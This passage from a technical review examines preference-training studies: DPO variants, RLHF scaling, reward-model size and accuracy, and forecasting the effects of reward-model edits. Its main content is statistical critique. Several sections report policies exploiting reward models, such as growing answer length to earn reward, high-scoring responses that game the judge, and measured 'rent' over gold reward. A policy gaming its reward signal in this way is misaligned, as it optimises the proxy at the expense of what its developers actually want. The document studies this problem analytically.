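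The 7-billion-parameter comparison used two seeds per method and had no corrected runs. The table reports a standard deviation of 0.0 for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and SimPO, so each pair of runs was really one run. SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points under strict scoring, the rule that favours it, but its scores varied by about that much between seeds at 1.5 billion parameters. First place is therefore uncertain even under that rule, although SimPO's 9.4-point lead over supervised fine-tuning is probably too large to be chance.

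### Twenty variants against one baseline

In a separate experiment, Li trained vanilla DPO and 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds each. Li reports that no variant beat vanilla DPO, although the best one, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), averaged 53.9% to DPO's 49.8% ($p = 0.013$). ORPO adds supervised fine-tuning to the preference loss. SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points.

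That $p$-value would be significant at the usual 5% level if it came from a single test, but Li made 19 comparisons. If no variant differed from DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. ORPO's $p$-value is above the corrected threshold of $0.05/19 = 0.0026$.

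To see how strict this is, take the standard deviations across seeds, 0.60 for ORPO and 2.27 for DPO. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60^2}{5} + \frac{2.27^2}{5}} \approx 1.05,$$

so ORPO's lead is 3.9 standard errors. With so few runs, the corrected threshold requires about 6 standard errors, or a lead of more than 6 points. An algorithm that was truly 4 points better than DPO would usually fail this test. The ordinary 95% interval for ORPO's advantage runs from about 1 to 7 points, and the Bonferroni-corrected one from about −2 to 10. The experiment failed to establish that ORPO is better, but it certainly didn't show that the two are equal.

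Li claims 80% power to detect differences of 1 point, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations. By a standard calculation, an effect of that size requires about 26 runs per method even without the correction, but the experiment had five. Showing that methods are equal would also require a different kind of test, in which the researcher chooses a difference too small to matter and shows that the interval lies within that margin.

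The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant, rather than the chance of any false positive. At a 5% limit, again only SimPO differs significantly from DPO. At a 10% limit, ORPO and a variant called DPOP are significantly better than DPO, and SimPO and AlphaPO are significantly worse.

According to the documentation of oxRL, Li's software, DPOP prevents the preferred response from becoming less likely, and ORPO's supervised term works in the same direction. On these problems, plain supervised fine-tuning scored 54.4%, slightly more than ORPO. A term that keeps the preferred solution likely might explain most of the gain, though this grouping of ORPO and DPOP comes from looking at the results first. Testing this explanation would require adding the same supervised term to several of the other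 losses.

Noise in DPO's five runs accounts for over 90% of the variance in the ORPO comparison, and all 19 comparisons share those runs. The usual advice for such designs is to give the baseline about $\sqrt{19} \approx 4.4$ times as many runs as each alternative. Fifteen more DPO runs, for a total of 20, would have nearly halved the standard error of the ORPO comparison.

Li also reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended training with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, and attributes this to the data-loader bug. Identical training followed by deterministic testing should give identical accuracy, as it did in the core experiments. Yet every variant has a nonzero standard deviation in accuracy, the smallest being 0.60. Until someone explains this, the standard deviations and the $p$-values that depend on them are hard to interpret.

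### One β for several losses

Li's core comparison gives DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO the same $\beta$ of 0.1 and the same learning rate of $10^{-6}$. As in the Pythia experiments, though, an equal $\beta$ does not mean equal strength. SimPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big).$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average per-token log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\gamma$ is a target margin, which Li sets to 0.5. To reach this margin, $a_w$ must exceed $a_l$ by $\gamma/\beta = 5$ nats per token, so a typical token in the preferred response must be $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely as one in the rejected response. Two fluent solutions to the same problem are normally much closer than that.

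DPO sums the log-probabilities over all tokens, while SimPO divides the sum by length. Suppose that both responses have 100 tokens and that training widens the gap between them by 0.5 nats per token in favor of the preferred one, relative to the reference. The DPO margin is $0.1 \times 50 = 5$, and the weight on that pair in later updates falls from 0.5 to 0.007. In SimPO, the same change from an equal start gives $0.1 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.45$, and the weight falls only from 0.62 to 0.61. With these settings, DPO mostly stops updating on a pair once it has separated the responses, whereas SimPO keeps updating with almost the same weight and has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves.

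This could contribute to SimPO's poor results at small sizes, although it doesn't explain why the same settings did well at 7 billion parameters. Li says the 20-variant experiment used each method's published defaults, untuned. SimPO scored 38.2% there and 38.7% in the core comparison, so it probably ran with the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in both. Sweeping SimPO's $\beta$ at 1.5 billion parameters, at about 15 minutes per run, would test whether this setting caused the poor results.

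When all methods share the same settings, an experiment estimates the effect of replacing the loss in an existing configuration, so the result also depends on which method that configuration happens to suit. Tuning each method separately instead estimates what each can achieve for a given amount of effort. In Spangher's dialogue experiment, for example, DPO did best at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ and IPO at $10^{-6}$, so a comparison at either rate alone would have favoured one of them. Spangher's sweep may not have gone low enough, though, because DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE did best at the lowest listed learning rate in all three combinations of task and reward.

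### From GSM8K to other tests

At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst trained policies are 19.3 points apart on GSM8K. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the gap is 0.54 points, from 26.5% for DPO to 27.0% for supervised fine-tuning. On the average of three general reasoning benchmarks, it is 0.47 points.

Li notes that SimPO rises from last on GSM8K to second on MATH, and that SGRPO drops from first to fourth. The MATH ranks carry almost no information, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores is smaller than the standard error of each score, which is about 0.6 points from question sampling alone with 5,000 problems.

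The differences between algorithms do shrink, but this doesn't show that the algorithm matters less on hard mathematics. Every policy trained on GSM8K problems, so the MATH results measure how well that training transfers. On the general benchmarks, all the policies scored within 0.3 points of the starting model, which suggests that training barely affected those abilities and so left little room for the algorithms to differ. The same explanation is likely for MATH, but Li gives no MATH score for the starting model to confirm it. Testing whether the algorithm matters for competition problems would require training on them.

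Li ranks the design choices by their effect on GSM8K: about 50 points for model scale, 10 for training paradigm, 9 for online or offline training, and 1 for the loss function. The starting models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters already differ by 56 points, so the figure for scale mostly reflects pretraining. The figure for the loss function is hard to reconcile with Li's own results. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO, IPO and KTO were 1.2 points apart before the seed correction and 3.2 points apart after it. With SimPO included, the spread is 13.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 5.6 at 7 billion.

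Li also advises practitioners to invest in better data instead of new losses, but the benchmark never varied the preference data. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) kept DPO and its training settings fixed and compared five public preference datasets. When they started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, GSM8K accuracy ranged from 71.9% to 77.3% depending on the dataset. That 5.5-point spread is almost the same as the spread among Li's four preference losses at the same model size. The two studies used different checkpoints of the model, and Djuhera's datasets cover much more than mathematics, so the match may be a coincidence. On GSM8K, at least, these results give little reason to rank the choice of data far above the choice of loss.

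## Developers' studies of reward-model size, policy size and data volume

Li's runs stopped at 7 billion parameters. Companies that develop their own models can afford to train much larger ones, and several have published experiments that vary policy size, reward-model size or the amount of data, usually one at a time.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) described an early series of policies with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Preference training lowered the benchmark accuracy of the small policies but helped those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. In a later series with larger policies, the trend reversed.

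### Why larger policies gained less

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, with policies of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on preference pairs for chat and on right-or-wrong labels for maths and code. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems) fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest.

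This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because the losses there came at small sizes that Hou's team did not test. Anthropic also trained for helpful and harmless conversation, so its benchmark results were a side effect, whereas Hou's team rewarded maths and code directly.

The shrinking gains could be a ceiling effect, because a policy that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to correct. For example, in *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) put reasoning models of 8 and 14 billion parameters through the same sequence of reinforcement-learning stages. On LiveCodeBench, the smaller model rose from 56.7% to 71.4% and the larger one from 63.1% to 74.6%. The larger model gained fewer points (11.5 against 14.7), but training removed nearly the same share of each model's errors (31% for the larger and 34% for the smaller).

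The same arithmetic explains less of the Tsinghua result. The 9-billion-parameter policy started at an average of 32.3% on the three benchmarks, so its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. The 200-billion-parameter policy would have had to start at about 71% for its 1.9-point gain to remove the same share. Even if it scored 90% on MATH, it would have had to average about 62% on the other two benchmarks, which would have been very high for a model at the end of 2024. A simple ceiling is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

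Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate rewards explain why larger policies gain less. Their 32-billion-parameter reward model was 3.6 times as large as the smallest policy and less than a sixth as large as the biggest, so it may have been too weak to improve the biggest one much. But the gains still shrank as the policy grew when they used a 200-billion-parameter reward model, which was at least as large as every policy. A reward model smaller than its policy therefore can't be the whole cause. A large reward model can still be inaccurate, and a strong policy's mistakes may be harder to spot.

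Replacing the reward model with an exact check would test this. Xu's team did so on the APPS programming problems, and PPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning grew with policy size. The result covers one benchmark and a narrower range of sizes, but it shows that larger policies don't always gain less.

Scale is the hardest explanation to establish for the smaller gains of larger policies. Hou's team used the same training strategy at every size and ran most of their experiments on the 9-billion-parameter policy, so the settings may have suited that policy best. Attributing the smaller gains to scale would require comparing policies that start with equal room to improve, scoring them exactly and tuning each size separately. In OpenAI's 2022 simulation, the larger of two policies also gained less, but the two differed little in how much they overoptimized.

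### A larger reward model or more responses

One of Hou's experiments is a full factorial design, although the paper presents it as a comparison of PPO with GRPO. It tests every combination of the two algorithms, two reward-model sizes and two numbers of responses per prompt, all with the 9-billion-parameter policy. The table gives each combination's average score on MATH, GPQA, LiveCodeBench, GSM8K and MMLU. The starting model scores 50.7.

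| Algorithm | 9B reward model, 4 responses | 9B reward model, 16 responses | 32B reward model, 4 responses | 32B reward model, 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 52.3 | 53.0 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 52.0 | 53.1 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Enlarging the reward model adds 1.0 point on average, sampling 16 responses instead of 4 adds 0.5, and switching from PPO to GRPO adds 0.1. (The team stabilised GRPO by shrinking its negative rewards, so the near tie is between PPO and a modified GRPO.)

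The larger reward model adds 1.4 points with 4 responses per prompt but only 0.7 with 16, so extra sampling should help less when a developer already uses the larger reward model. Halving the difference between those gains gives an interaction of about −0.4. Each cell has one run, but the two algorithms perform so similarly that their runs can serve as rough repeats. On that assumption, a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.17 and each effect has a standard error of about 0.12, so the interaction is about three standard errors from zero.

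A separate PPO series used 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 responses per prompt, and most of the improvement came between 1 and 4. Batch size grew in proportion, from 128 to 2,048 samples per update, because the team wanted every run to make the same number of updates. Larger batches alone had improved PPO in Xu's staged experiments, so they may account for some of the gain here. Comparing 128 prompts with 16 responses each against 2,048 prompts with one response each would hold the batch size constant.

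The reward scaling may have changed as well. The team used GRPO's formula to standardise rewards within each prompt's group of responses. With a single response, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the one-response run must have used another rule, which the paper doesn't describe. This affects the step where the improvement was largest.

These benefits are also specific to reasoning. On the chat portion of AlignBench, the policy trained with the smaller reward model did better, and scores dropped significantly at 16 responses. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have overfitted noise in the human preferences.

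### More prompts and different prompts

When Hou's team trained on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but MATH and LiveCodeBench scores levelled off early. Best-of-$n$ selection with the same reward models also improved results far more than training the policies did, so the reward models could select better answers than the policies learned to produce.

Data for the reward model were more useful, especially when they covered more questions. The team compared datasets of the same size that covered either all or some of its 11,000 maths questions. For example, 55,000 solutions could be 5 for every question or 40 each for an eighth of the questions. Reward models trained on more questions were consistently better at picking correct answers. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the number of comparisons and the variety of prompts had grown together, and the Tsinghua result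 suggests that variety accounted for some of that improvement.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance found no benefit from training the policy on more prompts. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they added five million newly collected prompts to an original million, and the overall test score stayed at 37.7. Their policies had about 25 and 150 billion parameters.

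The team traced this to the rewards. For tasks without a program to check the answer, a generative reward model compared each response with a reference, and a score of 0.5 meant equal quality. The reference was a known answer for reasoning tasks and the best of several SFT model responses for other tasks. About 90% of the new prompts produced scores above 0.5, but on inspection, many of the high-scoring responses were worse than the reference and exploited the reward model.

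Shen's team therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between kinds of task, and added them to the original million prompts. They also put coding and maths prompts first in training. Together, these changes raised the overall score by 1.1 points at both policy sizes. On a harder test, the smaller policy gained 1.2 points and the larger gained 1.4, of which prompt selection alone accounted for 1.1. These gains are measured against ordinary PPO rather than the starting model, so they can't be compared with the shrinking gains in Hou's series.

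Raising the share of new prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the policy worse. Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce, which fits the results better than the idea that more data is harmful. They selected prompts from the lowest score upwards, so each larger set added higher-scoring prompts, where exploitation was more common, and the amount and type of prompt changed together. Comparing the lowest 10% with the next 10%, at equal size, would isolate the effect of type. The run with all five million new prompts matched the baseline instead of falling well below it, so the high-scoring prompts may mostly have displaced useful ones.

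The point at which improvement stopped also varied with the scorer. Test scores rose throughout training on tasks that programs checked, until about step 2,800 on tasks where the reward model had a known answer, and until about step 2,100 where it did not. The scorer is the most likely cause, but the tasks also differed, since a program can check code but not a story. An effect of the scorer would also help to explain the early plateau in Hou's series. In Nemotron-Cascade, the largest gain on LiveCodeBench came from the coding stage, which relied on running the programs and took place well after earlier stages had raised the score.

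### A small reward model and longer answers

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on preference pairs from the same collection, then used each to train one 7-billion-parameter policy. The main outcome was the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to difficult prompts. They calculated the score with and without style control, a statistical adjustment that removes the estimated effect of features such as length and formatting.

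The largest reward model produced the highest score under style control. With the smallest, the policy's score was much lower under style control because, according to the training records, the policy had earned higher rewards by writing longer answers. Response length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. A comparison without style control would have missed much of the harm from using the smallest reward model.

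Using the largest reward model instead of the smallest also raised the score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, by about 3 points, or about one of the exam's 30 questions. On programming benchmarks, the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1 point.

The KL penalty complicates the comparison. The team states that every run used the recipe it had developed with the 72-billion-parameter reward model, and that this recipe has no KL penalty. But it also reports that small reward models give noisier scores and need a KL penalty and adjusted rewards to keep training stable, which fits the interaction that Eisenstein's team found. The experiment may therefore measure the effect of size in the setting that best suits the largest model, and tuning the penalty for each size might narrow the gap.

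The policy stayed at 7 billion parameters, and every reward model was at least that large. The results therefore can't show whether a larger policy would exploit the small reward model sooner, or whether a reward model's absolute size matters or its size relative to the policy. In the 2026 creative-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, policies also kept improving as the judge's size increased past their own.

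### Does size work through accuracy?

The larger reward models were also more accurate. In order of size, the four scored 92.0%, 93.2%, 93.6% and 95.2% on RewardBench. Training policies against a small and a large reward model of equal accuracy would test whether accuracy is all that matters. Wang's team had a 14-billion-parameter reward model, built on Qwen3, that scored 91.7% with reasoning switched off, almost the same as the 7-billion-parameter one. The team does not report training a policy against the 14-billion-parameter model.

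Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, held size fixed and varied accuracy. They trained ten reward models of 8 billion parameters on the same data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. The outcome was the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved:

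$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy trained on the proxy, and $\pi^*$ a policy trained directly on the gold model with the same settings.

More accurate proxies generally trained better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Accuracy therefore matters even when size doesn't change, but proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different outcomes. The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent pairs. Reversed labels are also an artificial source of error, and a small model's mistakes may be more systematic.

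Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply if the proxy were simply the gold reward plus independent, bell-shaped noise, the model of regressional Goodhart in the 2022 paper. Let $c$ be the expected increase in gold reward for each unit of proxy reward. They solved the relation numerically, but a standard result for normal variables gives it exactly for two randomly chosen responses to a prompt:

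$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{c}.$$

An accuracy of 75% gives $c = 0.5$, and 90% gives $c = 0.90$. The RewardBench scores from Nemotron-Cascade give 0.94 for the smallest reward model and 0.98 for the largest, though these values are only indicative because RewardBench pairs are not random responses from the policy. A systematic bias towards length would make answers grow longer and longer, whereas a 4% difference in the value of each unit of reward would not. Such a bias might reduce accuracy on a fixed test only slightly while affecting every response that the policy learns to write.

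Wen's results also depart from the simple noise model. As best-of-$n$ selection became stronger, the gold reward hardly fell with one gold model, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some with similar accuracy. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when measured on test pairs whose preferred response ranked near the top, probably because PPO moves the policy towards such responses.

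Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared nine existing reward models by using each to train a policy. Each reward model scored the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on pairs made up of the top-scoring response and one at a randomly chosen rank. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies and three unmodified models. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with earlier human votes and how its policy scored. Each policy's score has a 95% interval of about ±10 points.

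| Reward model | Agreement with human votes | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

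The largest of the nine reward models came last, and four brought no improvement. The policy's score has a correlation of 0.71 with agreement and −0.27 with the logarithm of size. Both estimates are imprecise because there are only nine points, and the 95% interval for the correlation with agreement runs from about 0.1 to 0.9. The reward models also differ in training data and design, so the negative correlation doesn't show that greater size lowers the score.

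Two pairs of reward models, each pair from a single developer, allow a closer comparison of sizes. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Athene family raised the policy's score by 7 points, which is within the error. Going from 7 to 20 billion in the InternLM2 family lowered it by 31 points, which gives the policy trained with the smaller model an expected win rate of 54% against the other. In both pairs, the reward model that agreed more often with human votes produced the higher-scoring policy, regardless of size. But the larger InternLM2 model was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones (63% against 60%), so whether the more accurate reward model trains the better policy depends on how accuracy is measured. Scores on RewardBench, the measure Nemotron-Cascade used, correlated negatively with the policies' scores. A reward model's performance on its weakest categories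 of prompt predicted the policy's score better than its average performance did.

Frick's experiment puts much less optimization pressure on a reward model than NVIDIA's. Frick used each reward model once, to rank the starting policy's responses for DPO, whereas the policy in Nemotron-Cascade repeatedly generated new responses and could drift towards whatever the reward model overrated. If larger reward models resist such drift better, Frick's votes would barely show it. A test would require long training on fresh responses against small and large reward models with equal accuracy. Reversing some of the larger model's training labels might make their accuracy equal. The closest existing evidence is Gao's comparison of small and large reward models with equal test loss, which covered only best-of-$n$.

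## A planned fractional factorial experiment on reward-model edits

Frick and colleagues stopped at nine reward models because training and testing a policy for each one cost so much. Developers who edit a reward model, for instance to stop it overrating long answers, face a similar problem because they usually learn whether the edit worked only after a training run. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces an edit that reduces reward-model bias, and part of its evidence likewise comes from training two policies with GRPO.

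In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence tested whether a developer can predict the effect of a reward-model edit before training. They changed four factors at once in a fractional factorial design and fixed their forecasts before the runs began.

### Eight edited reward models and a placebo

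The factors are the rewards for four features of a response: headers and bold text (A), list markers (B), a closing summary (C) and a list of external resources (D). A typical response from the starting policies had about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers. 39% of responses ended with a summary, and only 3% had a resource list.

To change one of these rewards, the team paired each response with a copy that had the feature deleted. They scored both with the original reward model and took $\Delta$ as the full response's score minus the copy's. They then trained an edited model to prefer the full response with probability $\sigma(\Delta + \delta)$, where $\delta$ is the dose. If a response scores 1 point higher with its headers than without them, the target probability is 73% at a dose of zero, 99% at +4 and 5% at −4.

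The placebo is a ninth reward model, trained on the same 5,997 pairs in the same order but with every dose at zero. Nearly 3,000 of those pairs were new, so training on them might change the original model slightly even at zero dose. Comparing the edited models with the placebo removes that change and leaves only the effect of the doses.

The high and low doses were +4 and −4 for both headers and list markers, +2 and −1.5 for summaries, and +1.5 and 0 for resource lists. A response loses score when a program deletes its headers or its list markers. The last two columns show how much the edit changed that loss, in standard deviations of the original model's scores.

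| Cell | Headers (A) | List markers (B) | Summary (C) | Resource list (D) | Measured change, headers | Measured change, list markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | Low | Low | Low | Low | −0.67 | −0.28 |
| 1001 | High | Low | Low | High | +0.74 | −0.20 |
| 0101 | Low | High | Low | High | −0.87 | +0.44 |
| 1100 | High | High | Low | Low | +0.65 | +0.34 |
| 0011 | Low | Low | High | High | −0.45 | −0.38 |
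| 1010 | High | Low | High | Low | +0.67 | −0.22 |
| 0110 | Low | High | High | Low | −0.46 | +0.49 |
| 1111 | High | High | High | High | +0.60 | +0.24 |

A dose of 4 corresponds to 1.85 standard deviations, so the edits achieved at most about half of the intended change. All 16 measured changes are in the intended direction, and 15 pass the threshold Wang's team set, which was three times the noise. The team used the measured changes in its analyses.

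Each policy was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained for 600 steps with RLOO against the original reward model. Six of these policies, which differed only in seed, trained for another 50 steps against the placebo. From each resulting checkpoint, the team ran nine 200-step continuations, one per reward model, for a total of 54 runs. Continuations from the same checkpoint shared a seed and prompt order.

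The experiment has six runs per cell, far more than most experiments on preference training. But the team trained each edited reward model only once, so any accidental quirk of that model affects all six runs in its cell.

### What the eight cells mix together

Wang's team ran eight of the 16 possible cells, the ones in which $D = ABC$ with the low level coded as −1 and the high level as +1. In cell 1001, for example, $ABC = (+1)(-1)(-1) = +1$, so D is high.

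Every factor squares to 1, so multiplying both sides by $D$ gives $ABCD = 1$ in every cell. Multiplying that equation by one or two factors gives the aliases:

$$A = BCD,\quad B = ACD,\quad C = ABD,\quad D = ABC,$$

$$AB = CD,\quad AC = BD,\quad AD = BC.$$

The same signs estimate both the main effect of headers and the three-way interaction of the other factors, so the experiment can estimate only their sum. Each two-way interaction estimate is also the sum of two interactions. Statisticians call this a resolution IV design. *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) notes that such a design can identify main effects separately from two-way interactions, even though it can't separate some of those interactions from each other.

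The main effects can be estimated if three-way interactions are negligible, but separating the paired two-way interactions requires subject-matter knowledge. There is a reasonable argument for separating $AB = CD$. Under the original reward model, deleting headers and bold text lowered a response's score by 0.17 standard deviations, deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03, and deleting both lowered it by 0.49, so the value of one kind of formatting depends on the other. Resource lists were rare at the start, so an interaction between them and summaries had less opportunity to matter.

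Using a fractional design saved very little compute here. The same 48 runs with edited models could have covered all 16 cells three times each. With constant error variance, both designs estimate an effect equally precisely, a classical result described in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026). A full design would have required eight more edited reward models, but these took little compute. All the scoring, sampling and reward-model training in the reported experiments took under 100 GPU-hours, compared with 770 for the factorial runs.

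### A forecast from responses the policy already writes

The forecast needs only samples from the current policy and their scores under the old and new reward models. Let $\Delta r$ be the change in a response's score. Reinforcement learning makes a response likelier when it scores above the other responses to its prompt. A feature should therefore become more common if the responses that contain a lot of it gain more from the edit than the rest:

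$$\text{change in the average of } f \;\approx\; \kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, \Delta r).$$

The covariance is taken within each prompt and then averaged over prompts, and $\kappa$ reflects how far training moves the policy. The invented example below has four equally likely responses to one prompt.

| Response | Headers | Tokens | $\Delta r$, edit 1 | $\Delta r$, edit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 200 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
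| Second | 2 | 300 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Third | 4 | 500 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Fourth | 6 | 600 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

Edit 1 adds 0.1 to the score per header, apart from a constant. The average number of headers is 3, so the covariance with headers is

$$\frac{(-3)(-0.3) + (-1)(-0.1) + (1)(0.1) + (3)(0.3)}{4} = 0.5.$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$, the forecast is 0.05 more headers per response. Multiplying each response's probability by $\exp(0.1\,\Delta r)$ and recomputing the average header count gives almost exactly the same answer. The covariance between $\Delta r$ and length is 35, so responses should also grow by 3.5 tokens, although the edit does not reward length.

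Wang's team compared this forecast with one based on how much score a response loses when a program deletes a feature. In edit 1, the loss from deleting a header rises by 0.1. Multiplying 0.1 by the variance of headers (5) gives 0.5, and multiplying it by their covariance with length (350) gives 35. Both results match the first forecast.

Edit 2 also adds 0.1 to the scores of the two longest responses, regardless of their headers. Deleting a header still lowers the score by 0.1 more than before, so the forecast based on that deletion effect doesn't change. The covariance forecast rises to 0.6 for headers and 42.5 for length, because it uses the whole change in score.

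### How well the forecasts did

The main analysis covers six of the eight edited models, because under the other two many responses grew until they hit the length limit. Six edits and four features make 24 changes to forecast. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign at all six starting policies. The covariance forecast and the price forecast both got all 20 directions right at the end of training, so the directions don't favour either method.

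The next table compares how well the forecasts predicted the sizes of the changes in headers, list markers and length. Each score is the share of the squared change that the forecast explained, so a forecast of no change would score zero.

| Experiment | Starting policies | Covariance | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial runs with RLOO | 6 | 82% | 50% |
| Repeat with equal reward spread | 3 | 66% | 59% |
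| Repeat with GRPO | 3 | 75% | 55% |
| Replacement reward models, refitted $\kappa$ | 3 | 77% | 30% |

For these figures, the team fitted a separate $\kappa$ to the results for each feature, so the advance forecasts covered only directions and relative sizes. The fitted values were between 41 and 49, whereas the theoretical optimum under a KL weight of 0.005 implies $1/0.005 = 200$. After 200 steps, the policies had moved roughly a quarter as far as the first-order theory predicts for full optimisation.

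The large gap in the first row comes from length, where the covariance forecast explained 84% of the change and the price forecast 7%. But length rose under all six edits, by 1.23 standard deviations on average. Predicting this same rise everywhere would explain 87% of the length change, based on the paper's cell averages. Adding that constant to the price forecast would raise its total from 50% to 81%, compared with 88% for the covariance forecast. The constant is calculated from the results, however, whereas the covariance forecast predicted longer responses under every edit before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the covariance forecast can predict a side effect that the price forecast misses, and weaker evidence that it can predict which edit lengthens responses most.

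The second row raises a related doubt, that the first batch varied the effective learning rate along with the four factors. RLOO does not rescale rewards, so a reward model whose scores vary more within a prompt acts like a higher learning rate. The edited models differed in this spread, which reached 1.56 times the placebo's. When the team equalised the spread, covariance's advantage fell from 32 points to 7.

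GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the team rescaled the scores the same way before forecasting its results. The forecasts were correct for all 22 stable directions. This repeat used only the six edits that had caused no problems under RLOO, so it can't show whether the other two would also have made length grow out of control under GRPO.

### The edit that looked best and ended worst

A developer mainly wants to know which edit will reduce exploitation of the reward model. The team measures exploitation as "rent", which is the original proxy reward minus a gold reward, after both are standardised. The gold reward is the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. Replacing the feature $f$ with rent in the covariance formula gives a forecast of how rent will change.

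| Cell | Forecast (covariance) | Change in rent, steps 20–30 | Change in rent, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | +0.009 | +0.023 | +0.070 |
| 1001 | +0.008 | +0.024 | +0.100 |
| 1111 | +0.005 | −0.001 | +0.004 |
| 1100 | +0.001 | −0.006 | +0.160 |
| 0000 | 0.000 | −0.008 | +0.106 |
| 0101 | −0.009 | −0.029 | +0.232 |

Early in training, the forecast ranked the six edits correctly except for swapping the top two, giving a rank correlation of 0.94. A random ranking would do this well less than 1% of the time. By the end of training, the correlation had fallen to −0.77. Cell 0101 had the best forecast and the best early result, but finished with the most rent. A 30-step trial run would have misled a developer in the same way.

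The early success also involved tiny differences. The best and worst edits were 0.05 standard deviations apart at steps 20–30 and 0.23 apart at the end.

A random ranking would reach −0.77 or lower about one time in 20. The reversal happened again when the team equalised the reward spread (−0.60) and when it used GRPO (0.89 early and −0.83 late), so chance variation between runs is unlikely to be the cause. But all three batches used the same six edits, so they don't show how often other edits would reverse.

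After seeing the results, the team proposed that some edits drive the policy much further from its starting point than others. The policies in cells 0000 and 0101, which cut the reward for headers, moved furthest, and their use of headers fell by more than twice the forecast amount. Once a policy writes quite different responses, the covariance computed from its old responses no longer describes its incentives.

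A follow-up tested this with a full factorial design of 27 runs, crossing three reward models, three KL weights and three starting policies. One reward model was the placebo, one raised the reward for formatting, and one cut it by the same amount. The policy moved further after the cut than after the rise in all nine comparisons, but gold reward did not fall correspondingly, so the results supported only part of the explanation.

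The effect of the edit also depended on the KL weight. At a weight of 0.02, the effect of the cut was 1.27 times the forecast and the effect of the rise was 0.35 times the forecast. At 0.005, both effects were about half the forecast. At 0.00125, the cut made every response reach the length limit.

### Replacing the whole reward model

The edits in the factorial design are artificial, so the team also tried three ordinary replacements for the original reward model, which had been trained on 3,000 preference pairs. Two were Qwen models trained on 20,000 and 80,000 pairs, and the third was a Llama model trained on 20,000. The team kept the values of $\kappa$ from the factorial runs, so it could predict the size as well as the direction of the changes in advance. These predictions explained 66% of the change in features and got all seven stable directions right.

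Rent fell and gold reward rose under every replacement, as forecast, and the order of the three replacements did not reverse. The rise in gold reward is better evidence than the fall in rent. The fall was easy to predict because the team measured rent with the original proxy throughout, and the control runs kept optimising that proxy after the others had stopped.

The Llama model raised gold reward by 0.07 standard deviations, although it was about as accurate as the original model on held-out pairs (both close to 80%). One possible reason is that the policy had spent over 600 steps learning to exploit the original model's particular errors. With only three replacements, a random forecast of their order would be right one time in six.

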